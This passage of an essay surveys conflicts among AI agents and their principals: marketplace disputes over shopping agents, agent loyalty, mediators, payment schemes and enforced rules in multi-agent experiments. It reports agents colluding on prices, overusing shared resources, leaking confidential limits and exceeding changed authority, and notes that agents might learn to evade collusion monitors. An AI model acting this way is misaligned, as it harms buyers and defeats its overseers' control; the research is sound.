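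Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

### Amazon's block on Muse

Two days before that decision, Meta had released Muse, a personal agent that can manage a calendar, make reservations and shop. By October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up. Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from it. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) observes that both moves rest on contract law, not hacking law. The accusation could still affect the hacking claims, because the Ninth Circuit limited its ruling to the facts before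 it.

Amazon complained that Meta had never told it the Muse agent would use the store, that the agent did not identify itself, and that it appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment details, which stay in secure storage until the agent needs them. Both companies could be right, since Meta's systems can store a password without the AI model ever reading it.

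The Perplexity ruling may not protect Muse. Comet contacts Amazon from the user's own computer, but PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp US only* explains that Muse has its own browser on a virtual machine in the cloud, so presumably a computer that Meta controls connects to Amazon. A court could still decide that the user is the one shopping, since she gave the order, but it could not rely on her own computer having made the connection.

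Other businesses have not settled on a common policy. *Businesses Treat Your AI Agent 3 Different Ways* (Manic, 2026) reports that three of them dealt with customers' agents in three different ways in October. *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* (Southern, 2026) reports that United Airlines introduced terms in November that require written permission for AI agents but still let search engines index its public pages. United argues that booking through an agent creates security risks and could break federal rules. Its chief executive also wants to avoid a new intermediary between the airline and its customers, according to *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026), which reports that United may cancel a passenger's reservation if it was made in breach of the terms.

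### Should the user's permission be enough?

The argument for the user is that she is only using software to do what she may already do by hand. EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the Perplexity case, argues that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. Few people would say that a shopper needs Amazon's permission to let her browser fill in her address. If site owners could exclude any agent they chose, a large shop could also decide which agents its customers may use, and favour its own. Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025.

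An agent differs from a human shopper in more than speed, though, because the company behind it may hold the login details of millions of people, and a single fault could cause errors in thousands of orders. Amazon's spokesperson compared services like Muse to food-delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is fair if Meta runs a business between shops and their customers, but less convincing if Muse is more like a neighbour who picks up a pizza for someone. Muse is a bit of both, since each purchase is for one person but Meta controls the service that makes it.

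The Restatement's disclosure rules don't settle the matter either, because they deal with hidden principals, and Amazon knows whose account is placing the order. It can't tell whether a person or a program is using the account, and it has good reasons to want to know, such as tracing a fault or stopping fraud. But if an agent identifies itself, Amazon can block it, so developers have a reason to hide their agents.

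A duty for agents to identify themselves would therefore be easier to justify if it came with a right of entry. A shop could exclude agents that hid what they were or misbehaved, but it would have to let other agents do whatever their users are allowed to do. This would protect the shop from most of the technical harms it complains about, but not from losing advertising income, which is a weaker reason to override a customer's choice.

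For now, a site owner can block agents by technical means or enforce its terms of service. Enforcing the terms is awkward because they bind the customer, so a shop that went to court might have to sue the person it is trying to sell to.

### Who is the agent working for?

Advertising brings Amazon $68.6 billion a year, nearly a tenth of its revenue. Perplexity argued that this was the real reason Amazon sued it, because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see the advertisements (quoted in RetailWire). By 25 November, Amazon and Meta were discussing an end to the block on Muse. *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reports that the main issues were how Muse would handle advertising and search results. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had said that outside agents would have to offer a "fair exchange of value".

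A deal that is fair to both companies could still be bad for the shopper. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. Her agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the company that runs the agent has an arrangement with the seller. She got what she asked for, and she may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach his duty of loyalty. Section 8.02 of the Restatement also forbids an agent to take a material benefit from a third party for a deal he makes on his principal's behalf, unless the principal gives informed consent.

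Economists and lawyers use the word "principal" differently. In the economic model of common agency, anyone who rewards the agent in order to influence it is a principal, including the seller who pays the commission. In law, the seller is a third party, and the user is still entitled to complete loyalty if the agent agreed to act for her.

An AI agent can't make such an agreement, so the company behind it has to have agreed instead. A shop's chatbot works for the shop, just as a sales assistant does, and its customers are third parties. Similarly, the heating assistant that the tenants' landlord installs is probably his agent, not Carla's. This fits OpenAI's priority order, in which a developer's instructions outrank a user's. Meta, however, offers Muse as a personal agent that acts for its user. If that amounts to an agreement to act on her behalf, a priority order that put Meta's commercial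 interests above hers would be hard to reconcile with the duty of loyalty. A company may try to avoid the duty by stating in its terms that it only supplies software.

If Amazon lets Muse in only if it shows sponsored products, users might well accept that, since the alternative could be no access at all. By the Restatement's standard, though, Meta would have to tell them about the arrangement and how it affects what Muse recommends. A line in the terms of service saying that Meta may receive payments from shops would probably not be enough. Researchers could test whether such payments change what an agent buys by giving it the same shopping tasks with and without a commission.

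A commission could also weaken a company's defence against a site owner. Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that the Assistant has no intent apart from what the user directs it to do. That would be much harder to argue if Perplexity were steering the Assistant towards sellers who paid. The court expressly left open what would follow if the company exercised more control.

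## What can a neutral arbiter do?

When principals can't agree and the law doesn't settle the matter, they can turn to an arbiter, a party outside the conflict who decides it or proposes a settlement. An arbiter can also help without deciding anything, for instance by changing what the principals stand to gain.

### An outsider between the principals and the agent

Bernheim and Whinston suggest two remedies for the weak incentives that independent principals give a shared agent. In the earlier example, three principals each gained 4 from a unit of effort. When they acted separately, they paid the agent a total rate of 3, although a total rate of 6 would have been best for them as a group.

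One remedy is a "principals' principal", an outsider who does not mind risk. He pays the principals according to the outcome and never deals with the agent. For each unit of output, he gives each principal 8, which is what the other two gain from it, and charges her 4, which is the other two's share of the ideal rate of 6. A unit is now worth 4 + 8 − 4 = 8 to her. At a total rate of 6, the extra risk costs 6 (k is still 1), so she offers the agent the remaining 2, and the three offers add up to 6. Each principal now chooses as if the whole group's gains and costs were her own.

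The outsider pays out a net 12 per unit and recovers it through fixed fees. Bernheim and Whinston set the fees so high that each principal ends up with only what she would have had if the agent had declined to take part, and the outsider keeps the rest. In this example the total gain is 27 without him and 36 with him, so the principals would presumably refuse to pay him more than 9.

The other remedy is an intermediary who is also risk-neutral and who alone deals with the agent. The principals promise him rewards for each outcome, and he makes the agent his own offer. The principals are then in effect dealing with a risk-neutral agent, so acting separately does no harm. Each principal passes on her full 4 per unit of output, so he collects 12. He offers the agent 6, because with a higher offer another unit of effort would cost him more than 12.

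Both arrangements fail if somebody can bypass them. If the principals' principal can deal with the agent, he becomes a fourth principal, who loses 12 whenever the agent produces another unit and will therefore charge the agent for working. The combined benefit is still 12, so the total rate falls to 12 / (1 + 4) = 2.4, which is worse than the 3 they had before he arrived. The formula gives the same 2.4 if the principals can secretly pay the agent themselves instead of going through the intermediary. With an AI agent, a company could prevent this by letting only the intermediary change the agent's instructions and permissions. The arrangement would fail if Carla could still write to the heating agent directly.

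### Mediators that play for both sides

In game theory, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) define a mediator as a reliable party that players can allow to play for them. It chooses actions based on the players' messages, following a plan fixed in advance. It can't force anyone to use it.

In *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, Tennenholtz describes a prisoner's dilemma with a mediator that cooperates on behalf of both players if both delegate to it. If only one delegates, the mediator defects on that player's behalf. The table shows the payoffs, with player 1's first.

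| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects | Player 2 delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 6 | 0, 6 |
| Player 1 defects | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Player 1 delegates | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 4, 4 |

If player 2 delegates, player 1 gets 4 by delegating, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. If player 2 does anything else, delegating gets player 1 the same payoff as defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting and sometimes better, and when both players delegate, neither gains by switching alone. Switching together can't make both better off either, because no outcome gives both of them more than 4.

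The two firms in the earlier dilemma could get the same result by making their agents' instructions depend on each other. With a mediator, they only need to trust the mediator's plan. The mediator makes cooperation safe, but the players still have to choose it. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, since a player who delegates alone gets the same 1 as before.

Tennenholtz also describes an arbiter whose only power is that people believe its promises. Two agents must each choose a fast or a slow service provider. An agent gets 6 if it has the fast one to itself and 4 if it has the slow one to itself. If both choose the same provider, each gets half as much. The arbiter promises to pay agent 1 10 if both choose the fast provider, and to pay agent 2 10 if both choose the slow one. Whatever the other does, agent 1 now does best with the fast provider and agent 2 with the slow one. They therefore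 choose different providers, and the arbiter pays nothing. Both are better off than if they had shared the fast provider, but agent 1 gets 6 and agent 2 gets 4, and the arbiter could have reversed this by swapping the promises.

### Learned mediators

Working out the mediator's plan by hand is hard in a long or complicated game. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) instead trained a mediator by trial and error, alongside the agents it might serve, to maximise the total reward of those that delegated to it.

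With more than two agents, this goal encourages free riding. Suppose three agents each have one unit of money, which they can keep or put into a pot. The pot doubles and the agents share it equally. If all three contribute, each gains 1. If the mediator contributes for only two delegators, each of them gains 1/3, while the third agent keeps its unit and gains 4/3, so it has no reason to join.

The mediator can solve this by contributing only three-quarters of the time when just two agents delegate. The outsider's expected gain then falls to 0.75 × 4/3 = 1, the same as it would get by joining. Ivanov and colleagues trained the mediator under two conditions: an agent that delegates should do at least as well as it would have done outside, and an agent that stays outside should do no better than if it had joined. With ten agents, the original mediator achieved 0.5% of the possible gain, and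 the one trained under these conditions achieved 83%. Longer delegation also helped. In a repeated game with three agents, the share of the possible gain rose from 48% when agents could withdraw every round to 99% when they delegated for ten rounds at a time.

Later work has tried giving the mediator less control. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025), in *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let it decide only who moves first. In one of their examples, two people want to go out together, but one prefers a film and the other a ballet. Whoever chooses first gets a reward of 2 and the other gets 1, so a mediator that alternates the first move evens out the totals. Their mediator also tracks past rewards, so it can give the lead again to an agent that has used it fairly. Zhu and Subramanian (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, use no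 mediator and instead have agents learn to commit to plans they have proposed.

Language models can also design mediators for themselves. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played four games in which selfish choices hurt everyone. Each model proposed a mediator, the players voted on the proposals, and each player then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the average score was 0.07 with no help, 0.70 with mediators, and 0.80 with contracts, under which players pay each other depending on what they do. The average was 0.59 when players repeated the game with the same partner, and at most 0.32 when they were shown a new partner's record.

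GPT-4o, the oldest model, scored only 0.24 with mediators, partly because it delegated inconsistently. The average with mediators rose to 1 in a simulated population where the more successful models spread. This is encouraging for more capable agents, because the models had instructions to maximise only their own points and cooperated mostly for that reason.

Tewolde and colleagues warn that the same methods could support collusion. If the sellers in Anthropic's pricing experiments had delegated to a mediator like this, it would have kept prices high for all of them, harming buyers while remaining neutral between the sellers.

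### Payments for an arbiter who does not know the parties' values

In the earlier auction, everyone knew that principal A gained 10 from option P, while B and C gained 6 and 3 from option Q. An arbiter who doesn't know these values has to ask the parties, who may exaggerate.

The economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed a solution in the 1960s and 1970s. The arbiter chooses the option with the highest total reported value and charges each party for the loss its presence causes the others. Here P wins by 10 to 9. Without A, the others would have had Q, worth 9 to them, so A pays 9. B and C pay nothing, because P would have won without either of them.

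Reporting honestly is then each party's best strategy, because its report affects which option wins but not the price it pays for a given result. If A reports 20, it still pays 9. If it reports 8, P loses and A misses a gain of 1. Suppose B exaggerates and reports 8, so that Q wins by 11 to 10. Without B, P would have won, which is worth 10 to A. Q is worth only 3 to C, so B pays the difference, 10 − 3 = 7, for a result worth 6 to it.

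The weakness is collusion. If B and C each report 11, Q wins by 22 to 10. Q would still have won by 11 to 10 without B, so B pays nothing. The same is true of C. They get Q free, although P is worth more. B could get the same result alone if it can enter a second agent under another name and have both report 11. An arbiter for AI agents would therefore have to check which principal is behind each one, since starting another copy is easy.

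The arbiter must also decide what to do with the 9 that A pays. If it keeps the money, it profits from disputes in which the losing side cares a great deal. If it shares the money equally among the three parties, B can gain by reporting 6.9 instead of 6. P still wins, by 10 to 9.9, but A now pays 9.9 and B's share rises from 3 to 3.3. Giving the money to an unconnected charity would avoid both problems but leave the parties poorer as a group. Like the earlier auction, the method also gives a rich tenant an advantage over a poorer one who is colder.

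### Negotiation, mediation and a formula on a power grid

*Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of settling a dispute between two agents. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and shared control of diesel generators and batteries in a simulated local power grid. One represented a cost-cutting program and sought to run the generators at 0.6 megawatts and draw 0.34 megawatts from the batteries. The other represented a program for maintaining emergency reserves and sought to keep the generators off and charge the batteries at 0.34 megawatts.

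In one arrangement, the agents negotiated directly. In another, a mediator agent collected their proposals and suggested compromises. In the last, a fixed formula replaced the mediator. It takes a weighted average of the proposals, and each agent's weight is

w = (distance of its first proposal from the last compromise) / (distance of its current proposal from the last compromise).

An agent that has halved its distance therefore gets a weight of 2. This is meant to reward flexibility, but with two agents and only one number to set, the compromise stays at the original midpoint. Suppose Ana starts at 19 degrees and Carla at 24, so the first compromise is 21.5. Ana then moves to 20.25 and gets a weight of 2, while Carla moves only to 23.5 and gets 1.25. The new average is still (2 × 20.25 + 1.25 × 23.5) / 3.25 = 21.5, because Ana's extra weight cancels her concession. The formula can improve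 on the midpoint only when there are several settings and each agent can give way on those it cares about less, as the cost agent on the grid did when it gave up diesel and held out for the batteries.

Poudel and colleagues ran each method 20 times. They scored the results from 0, the worst possible for that program, to 1, the best:

| Method | Cost program | Reserve program |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
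| Mediator agent | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Formula | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the first proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Direct negotiation beat the formula for both programs and had the highest total. Poudel and colleagues report that it reached the Pareto frontier, but its results varied a lot and were often lopsided. They also report that adding structure made the results steadier and fairer, but less efficient. The two programs' averages differ by 0.12 with the mediator and by 0.07 with either of the other methods, so the claim of greater fairness has to rest on the spread of individual trials.

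In the trials described in detail, one for each method, direct negotiation took 5 rounds and the mediator took 9. The formula produced no agreement within the 10-round limit because the reserve agent would not let the batteries switch from charging to discharging, so the system imposed the last weighted average. Every trial concerned the same hour of the same simulated day, and the ranking of the methods could easily change in another dispute. Still, the experiment gives reason not to assume that an arbiter will improve on direct talks.

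### AI in human disputes

People have also begun to take their own disputes to AI mediators. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) reports an experiment in which 164 people each played an online seller, and GPT-4o played a customer who complained of receiving the wrong basketball jersey. They argued about a refund, apologies and the bad reviews they had given each other. GPT-5 mediated some of the disputes, an untrained person mediated others, and the rest had no mediator.

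Talks broke down in 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 58% with a human mediator and 54% with no mediator, but these differences could be due to chance. After the AI mediator spoke, negative emotion in the sellers' messages, as rated by another AI model, fell from 0.24 to 0.18, while the human mediators had no significant effect. The AI also suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the humans. This seemed to lead to better deals when the two sides had different priorities, but the effect on their combined gains narrowly missed statistical significance. The experiment therefore supports using AI to calm people and suggest deals, but it doesn't yet show that AI settles more disputes. The human mediators were untrained, and professionals might have done better.

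*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) gives AI a smaller role. Its system talks privately with each side to prepare them, and a human mediator then runs the joint session.

Other systems help to decide who wins. On Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on disputed results. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) found that advanced language models with access to public information closely matched the final rulings, though they couldn't predict from a bet's wording whether a dispute would arise. The models weren't necessarily right, because if voters had bet on the result, a model that agreed with them might only be repeating their bias. These disputes are also about facts, so we can infer little from them about conflicts of aims.

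In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, which administers private arbitration, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. Both sides have to opt in, as the lawyer Sinnott notes. The AI, trained on the association's past construction awards, drafts a decision, and a human arbitrator reviews it, changes it if necessary and issues the binding award (American Arbitration Association, 2025).

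### What would make an arbiter neutral?

If the landlord chooses the arbiter and can replace it, the tenants have good reason to doubt its neutrality, even if each of its decisions looks reasonable. The players in *CoopEval* voted for their mediator, which is better, but a majority could still choose one that favours it. This matters less for a mediator in the game-theoretic sense, because anyone who dislikes its plan can refuse to delegate. In binding arbitration, neither side can withdraw once the case has begun, so each should be able to veto the arbitrator's appointment. The American Arbitration Association's requirement that both sides opt in gives them this veto, provided that neither side obtained the other's consent by hiding it in a contract the other could not refuse.

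How the arbiter is paid also matters. Hale and Gratch gave their human mediators a bonus of $1.50 to $3.00 if the two sides reached a deal, depending on how good it was, and no bonus otherwise. That is reasonable in an experiment, but in a real dispute it would give a mediator a reason to press someone into a deal they should refuse. A fixed fee split equally between the two sides is safer, though it doesn't remove every bias, because a company that brings hundreds of cases a year is a more valuable customer than a person who brings one.

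An arbiter that knows more can find better deals but can also do more damage. Hale and Gratch's mediators could see what each side cared about most, which makes trade-offs much easier to spot. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz's *Routing Mediators* studies how a mediator's ability to stop groups of players from breaking away depends on what it knows. But parties who reveal their limits need to know that the arbiter will keep those limits secret, and several models in Muses-Bench failed to do so.

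Even when their answers are secret, the parties may have a reason to lie. In the earlier house sale, the seller would accept as little as $480,000 and the buyer would pay up to $520,000. If the arbiter asks for their limits and splits the difference, the price is $500,000. But a seller who claims to need $500,000 gets $510,000. The arbiter could instead name a price before hearing either limit, and ask each side privately to accept or refuse. Neither can then gain by lying. But if the arbiter happens to name $470,000, the seller refuses and they lose a sale that both wanted.

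Another problem is that an AI arbiter may run on the same model as one party's agent. The arbiter might find that agent's reasoning more natural than its opponent's and miss the same errors. The agent could also test arguments on another copy of the model until one worked. In the jersey experiment, the mediator and the customer were both OpenAI models, but the study was not designed to detect favouritism. Researchers could test for it by having several models judge the same disputes while changing which model argues for which side. They should also swap the order in which the arbiter reads the two cases, since order might affect the decision. If the decision changes, the arbiter isn't reliable enough to decide that dispute.

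A losing party also needs a way to appeal. Another copy of the same model would be a poor reviewer because it is likely to repeat the mistake. A human is better, but one who starts from the AI's draft may be inclined to accept it. The American Arbitration Association could measure this effect by giving some cases to human arbitrators who have not seen the draft and comparing the awards. The review has to be good because American courts can set aside an award for evident bias but seldom for factual errors.

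An appeal also has to come before the decision does lasting harm. An arbiter that chose Rust for the backend in Anthropic's migration experiment could have told the agents to keep the Go and TypeScript versions until all three users had a chance to object. A cold night can't be undone, so the arbiter in Carla's building would have to hear her appeal quickly, or let her have the warmer setting until it did.

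## What can the rules of the environment do?

An environment rule applies to every agent in advance, whereas an arbiter handles one dispute at a time, usually after it has begun. The idea of designing the rules instead of the agents goes back to the 1990s. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, explains that Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin named their 1994 book on automated negotiation, "Rules of Encounter", after this idea. A year later, Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz described "social laws", limits that a designer puts on all the agents to prevent coordination failures while leaving their other choices to them.

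A good social law has to prevent harm and still leave every agent a way to reach its goal. Suppose several firms' robots share a loop of 12 squares around a warehouse. Two robots that meet head-on will collide, or will block each other until one backs away. If the warehouse requires every robot to move one square clockwise each second, robots that start on different squares stay the same distance apart, so they can't collide, and each can reach any square within 11 seconds. However, a robot now needs 11 seconds instead of one to reach the square just behind it. A ban on all movement would also prevent collisions, but the robots couldn't do any work.

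The designer of this rule doesn't need to know who owns each robot or whether it obeys its owner. But the rule can still favour somebody. If two robots want the last crate, the one with the shorter clockwise route gets it, although nobody chose that as a fair way to share out crates.

### The main tools

An environment operator can choose among several kinds of rule, which prevent different conflicts:

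| Tool | Conflict it can prevent |
|---|---|
| Separate workspaces and locks | Two agents change the same file and one overwrites the other |
| Limited permissions | An agent disables another agent's account or deletes its work |
| Quotas | Agents together use up a shared budget or stock |
| Verified identity | An agent poses as somebody else, or as a crowd |
| Reputation | An agent cheats one partner and moves on to the next |
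| Binding contracts | Agents harm each other because neither can rely on the other's promise |
| Graduated sanctions | An agent keeps breaking a rule that software can't enforce in advance |

Locks, permissions and quotas make a forbidden action impossible, which computer scientists call regimentation. Sanctions leave the action possible but penalise it, which they call enforcement. Regimentation works only if software can recognise the action when an agent attempts it. Software can therefore block a thermostat setting of 24 degrees, but not price collusion, because each price may look legitimate by itself.

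Separate workspaces often postpone a conflict. In Anthropic's migration experiment, separate workspaces would have let all three agents finish their versions of the backend, but only one version could have gone live.

A contract changes what the agents' principals stand to gain. In the earlier dilemma of two firms on one server, an agent that flooded it alone got its firm 4 and left the other firm with 1. Suppose the firms agree that a firm whose agent floods the server alone will pay the other 2. A firm then gets 3 if its agent holds back and 2 if its agent floods, whatever the other agent does. Any payment above 1 would make holding back the better choice. But both firms have to accept the contract, and somebody has to collect the payment.

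Haupt and colleagues (2024) gave contracts of this kind to agents that learn by trial and error, in simulated traffic, pollution and shared-resource problems. They proved that if the agents can see the whole situation and can choose from a wide enough range of contracts, every equilibrium brings the highest possible total reward. Tewolde and colleagues point out that some agents may get far more of that total than others. In their CoopEval tests, where a score of 1 is what each player gets if everyone cooperates, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 with contracts, while Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14. Tewolde and colleagues think Claude was sometimes too nice.

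Reputation did much worse than contracts in the same tests. Showing players how a new partner's earlier partners had behaved, as well as the partner's own record, lowered the average score from 0.32 to 0.23. The models even cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, so reputation gave them no incentive to cooperate.

### A stock that can run out

Quotas matter most when several agents draw on a resource that renews itself. Suppose five agents share a stock of 100 units, and whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to 100. If each takes 10 per round, they leave 50, which grows back to 100, so they can keep taking that amount indefinitely.

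If each takes 15, they leave 25, which grows to 50. In the next round they want 75 units but can have only 50, or 10 each, and nothing remains. Each agent ends up with 25 units, less than it would have after three rounds of restraint. A single greedy agent can do the same damage more slowly. If one takes 15 and the others 10, the stock falls from 100 to 90, 70 and then 30, which is too little for the fourth round.

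Agents have an incentive to overuse the resource because most of the loss falls on others. Suppose one agent takes 11 units while the rest take 10. The 49 units left grow to 98, so the group must take 2 fewer in the next round to bring the stock back to 100. If they share that cut equally, each agent loses 0.4, so the one that took 11 still gains 0.6 overall.

A quota of 10, enforced by software that won't release an eleventh unit to any agent, protects the stock however greedy the agents are. But the operator has to choose the right quota and keep it up to date. If a drought destroys 20 units and the quota stays at 10, the stock falls from 80 to 60 to 20 and then runs out. A quota of one-tenth of the current stock would hold it at 80, and one round with a quota of 6 would restore it to 100.

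*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used the same arithmetic to test language models without a quota. In its simulation, GovSim, five agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or a river that factories pollute. Each month, they privately choose how much to take, then see what the others took and talk. A run succeeds if the resource lasts 12 months. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 8 of 15 runs (53.3%), followed by Claude 3 Opus with 46.7% and GPT-4 Turbo with 40%. Eight of the 13 models in the main comparison never succeeded.

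Conversation reduced overuse by 21%, and groups lasted longer when the prompt asked each agent to consider what would happen if everyone acted as it did. But when a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined a settled group of four GPT-4o agents, the success rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In one of the better runs, the newcomer overfished at first, then cut back after the others talked to it.

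All those models are now old. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely reproduced the results and found that models trained specifically for reasoning did better than general models of similar size. But *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites other experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation. The findings may be compatible, because restraint in GovSim benefits even a selfish agent if the others show it too, so foresight helps, whereas in a game played only once, a selfish agent that thinks clearly will take what it can.

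### When agents write the rules

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let the agents in a GovSim fishery make binding laws. The agents proposed laws as short Python programs, software checked each one on a copy of the world, and the agents voted. Laws that passed ran automatically every round. Each agent needed 7 fish per round and dropped out permanently if its catch and savings fell short. A run succeeded if the group lasted 12 rounds and no agent dropped out for lack of fish, though the group could remove members by law.

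Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, for a total of 40 runs in each condition. When fish were plentiful, groups succeeded in 52.5% of runs without laws and 75% with them, a difference that could be due to chance given the number of comparisons. When the lake's yield fell to 28 fish per round, below the 35 that five agents needed, laws made almost no difference. One group succeeded with them and none did without them.

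The agents thought of laws that might have saved the group but wouldn't pass them. Across all three levels of scarcity, they approved 35.4% of proposed catch limits but only 1.6% of proposals whose preview named an agent to be removed. In a separate test, Rehm put variants of one removal law to many votes. It passed 8% of the time when the preview named an agent who would be removed immediately, and 55% when the removal would happen in a later round and the preview showed no effect. Some difference remained even when voters were shown the full code.

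A shared reserve of 100 units raised the success rate under the worst scarcity from 2.5% to 27.5%, and all five agents stayed in ten of the eleven successful runs. Giving the agents more time to reason produced the same rate, but every successful group succeeded by removing members. A rule can divide scarce resources among agents, but here only the reserve let most successful groups avoid removing anyone.

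### Enforced rules and written instructions

Real fishing communities have often managed better than GovSim's early agents. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found in 1990 that communities whose shared resources lasted for generations tended to monitor how people used them and to punish rule-breaking lightly at first, then more heavily if it continued. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether such graduated sanctions also work on AI agents, and whether a written ban would work equally well.

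In one simulation, two agents ran competing firms that could make the same two products. The price of each product fell as the firms supplied more of it. The agents could collude without exchanging messages if each firm specialised in one product and largely left the other to its rival.

Some agents played without rules, and others had a written ban on collusion in their prompts. For the rest, software checked the published results for signs that the firms had divided the market. An agent that showed those signs got a warning, then a fine and then a suspension, and it could regain good standing by changing its behaviour. In 90 runs under each arrangement, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules and 5.6% of runs with sanctions. The written ban brought no reliable improvement.

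The reasoning behind the sanctions is that a selfish agent will stop colluding if

p × S ≥ G,

where G is the extra profit from colluding, p is the chance that colluding leads to a sanction, and S is what the sanction costs the agent. If collusion brings in an extra 10 and the chance is one in four, the sanction has to cost at least 40. An operator that is bad at detecting breaches therefore needs harsher penalties, which will also hurt more when it punishes an innocent agent.

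The result is good evidence that an operator shouldn't rely on a written ban in a prompt. It is less clear that the penalties account for the whole effect. Agents in the sanctions group also received a notice every round with their status, the possible penalties and advice on how to recover, so they had far more reminders than agents with only the ban. Running the experiment with the notices but no fines would show how much the reminders contributed. The software also looked for the same kind of market patterns that the researchers used to score collusion, so the agents might have learned to avoid those patterns while keeping prices high. Finally, the agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and stronger models may be more likely to follow a written ban.

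### From one company to the open internet

Somebody has to be able to impose a sanction or a quota. In their report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers according to how much governance the agents have in common:

| Tier | Who makes the rules | What an organisation can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | The one organisation that runs every agent | (It has full control) |
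| Federated governance | The participants jointly, or a platform that sets the terms | Inspect or change every agent, see all the logs, test the whole system or undo a deal by itself |
| Open environment | Nobody, though some participants may adopt voluntary standards | Count on a shared contract, demand proof of identity, monitor all the agents or order them to stop |

An "organisation" here can be as small as a team, so two departments of one company may need the arrangements of the federated tier.

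Those arrangements have two layers. The agreement layer is what the participants promise one another, such as limits on use, a shared meaning for words like "deadline", joint testing, incident reports and a way to settle disputes. The infrastructure layer is the technology the agents work through, which can check identities, keep tamper-evident logs, ration a resource and halt trading in an emergency. In the shared-stock example, the agreement would limit each firm's agent to 10 units, and the infrastructure would block any withdrawal beyond that. Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint is not enough, because a firm that restrains its agents will soon lose out to firms that don't.

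One of their examples shows how much an organisation gives up when it leaves the singular tier. A company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware in an online marketplace. During several days of negotiation, a manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The manager could cancel the order if it were internal to the company, but another firm is relying on the deal, so the company has to use the marketplace's dispute process. The marketplace could have prevented this by requiring agents to confirm their authority before closing a deal, or by allowing a cooling-off period.

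In an open environment, there may be no such process. Reid and colleagues recommend treating every unknown agent as a possible adversary. An organisation can give its own agent a narrow job and few permissions, which makes the agent safer but less useful. Or it can let a more capable agent deal with others that have adopted the same voluntary standards, though much of the technology for checking this doesn't yet exist. An organisation can also end up in an open environment by accident. For example, a company may have built its service chatbot for human customers, some of whom now send agents that the company doesn't govern and has never tested.

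### Constitutions for buildings and networks

Ghoroghi proposes that buildings whose agents serve different people should have constitutions. Anthropic's constitution for Claude shapes the character of one company's model. A building's constitution would instead be a set of machine-readable rules that meet four conditions:

- They bind every agent in the building, whoever made it.
- They govern how people make, change and repeal the ordinary rules, such as tariffs and temperature limits.
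- They are harder to change than the ordinary rules.
- Machinery separate from the agents enforces them while the building is in use.

In the tenants' building, an ordinary rule might set the maximum temperature at 21 degrees. The constitution might require the consent of the owner and two tenants to change this limit, and forbid any ordinary rule that lets a bedroom fall below 16. People who disagree about the temperature may still agree on rules like these, because they can't be sure which side of a future dispute they will be on. The "constitution" for Ash's chat server failed the third condition, because one researcher could edit the document whenever he liked.

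To enforce the constitution, Ghoroghi would put a "digital twin", a continuously updated computer model of the building, between the agents and the equipment. If Carla's agent requested 24 degrees, the twin would block the command before it reached the boiler because it broke the limit. A fine, by contrast, would work only if her agent tried to avoid losing money. But if a sensor beside the boiler reads four degrees too high, the twin may block heating to a cold flat. Ghoroghi compares the twin to an imperfect court, which is still very different from no court. He leaves open who should audit it and what remedy tenants should have when it is wrong. The proposal is a research agenda, and nobody has yet tested it in a building.

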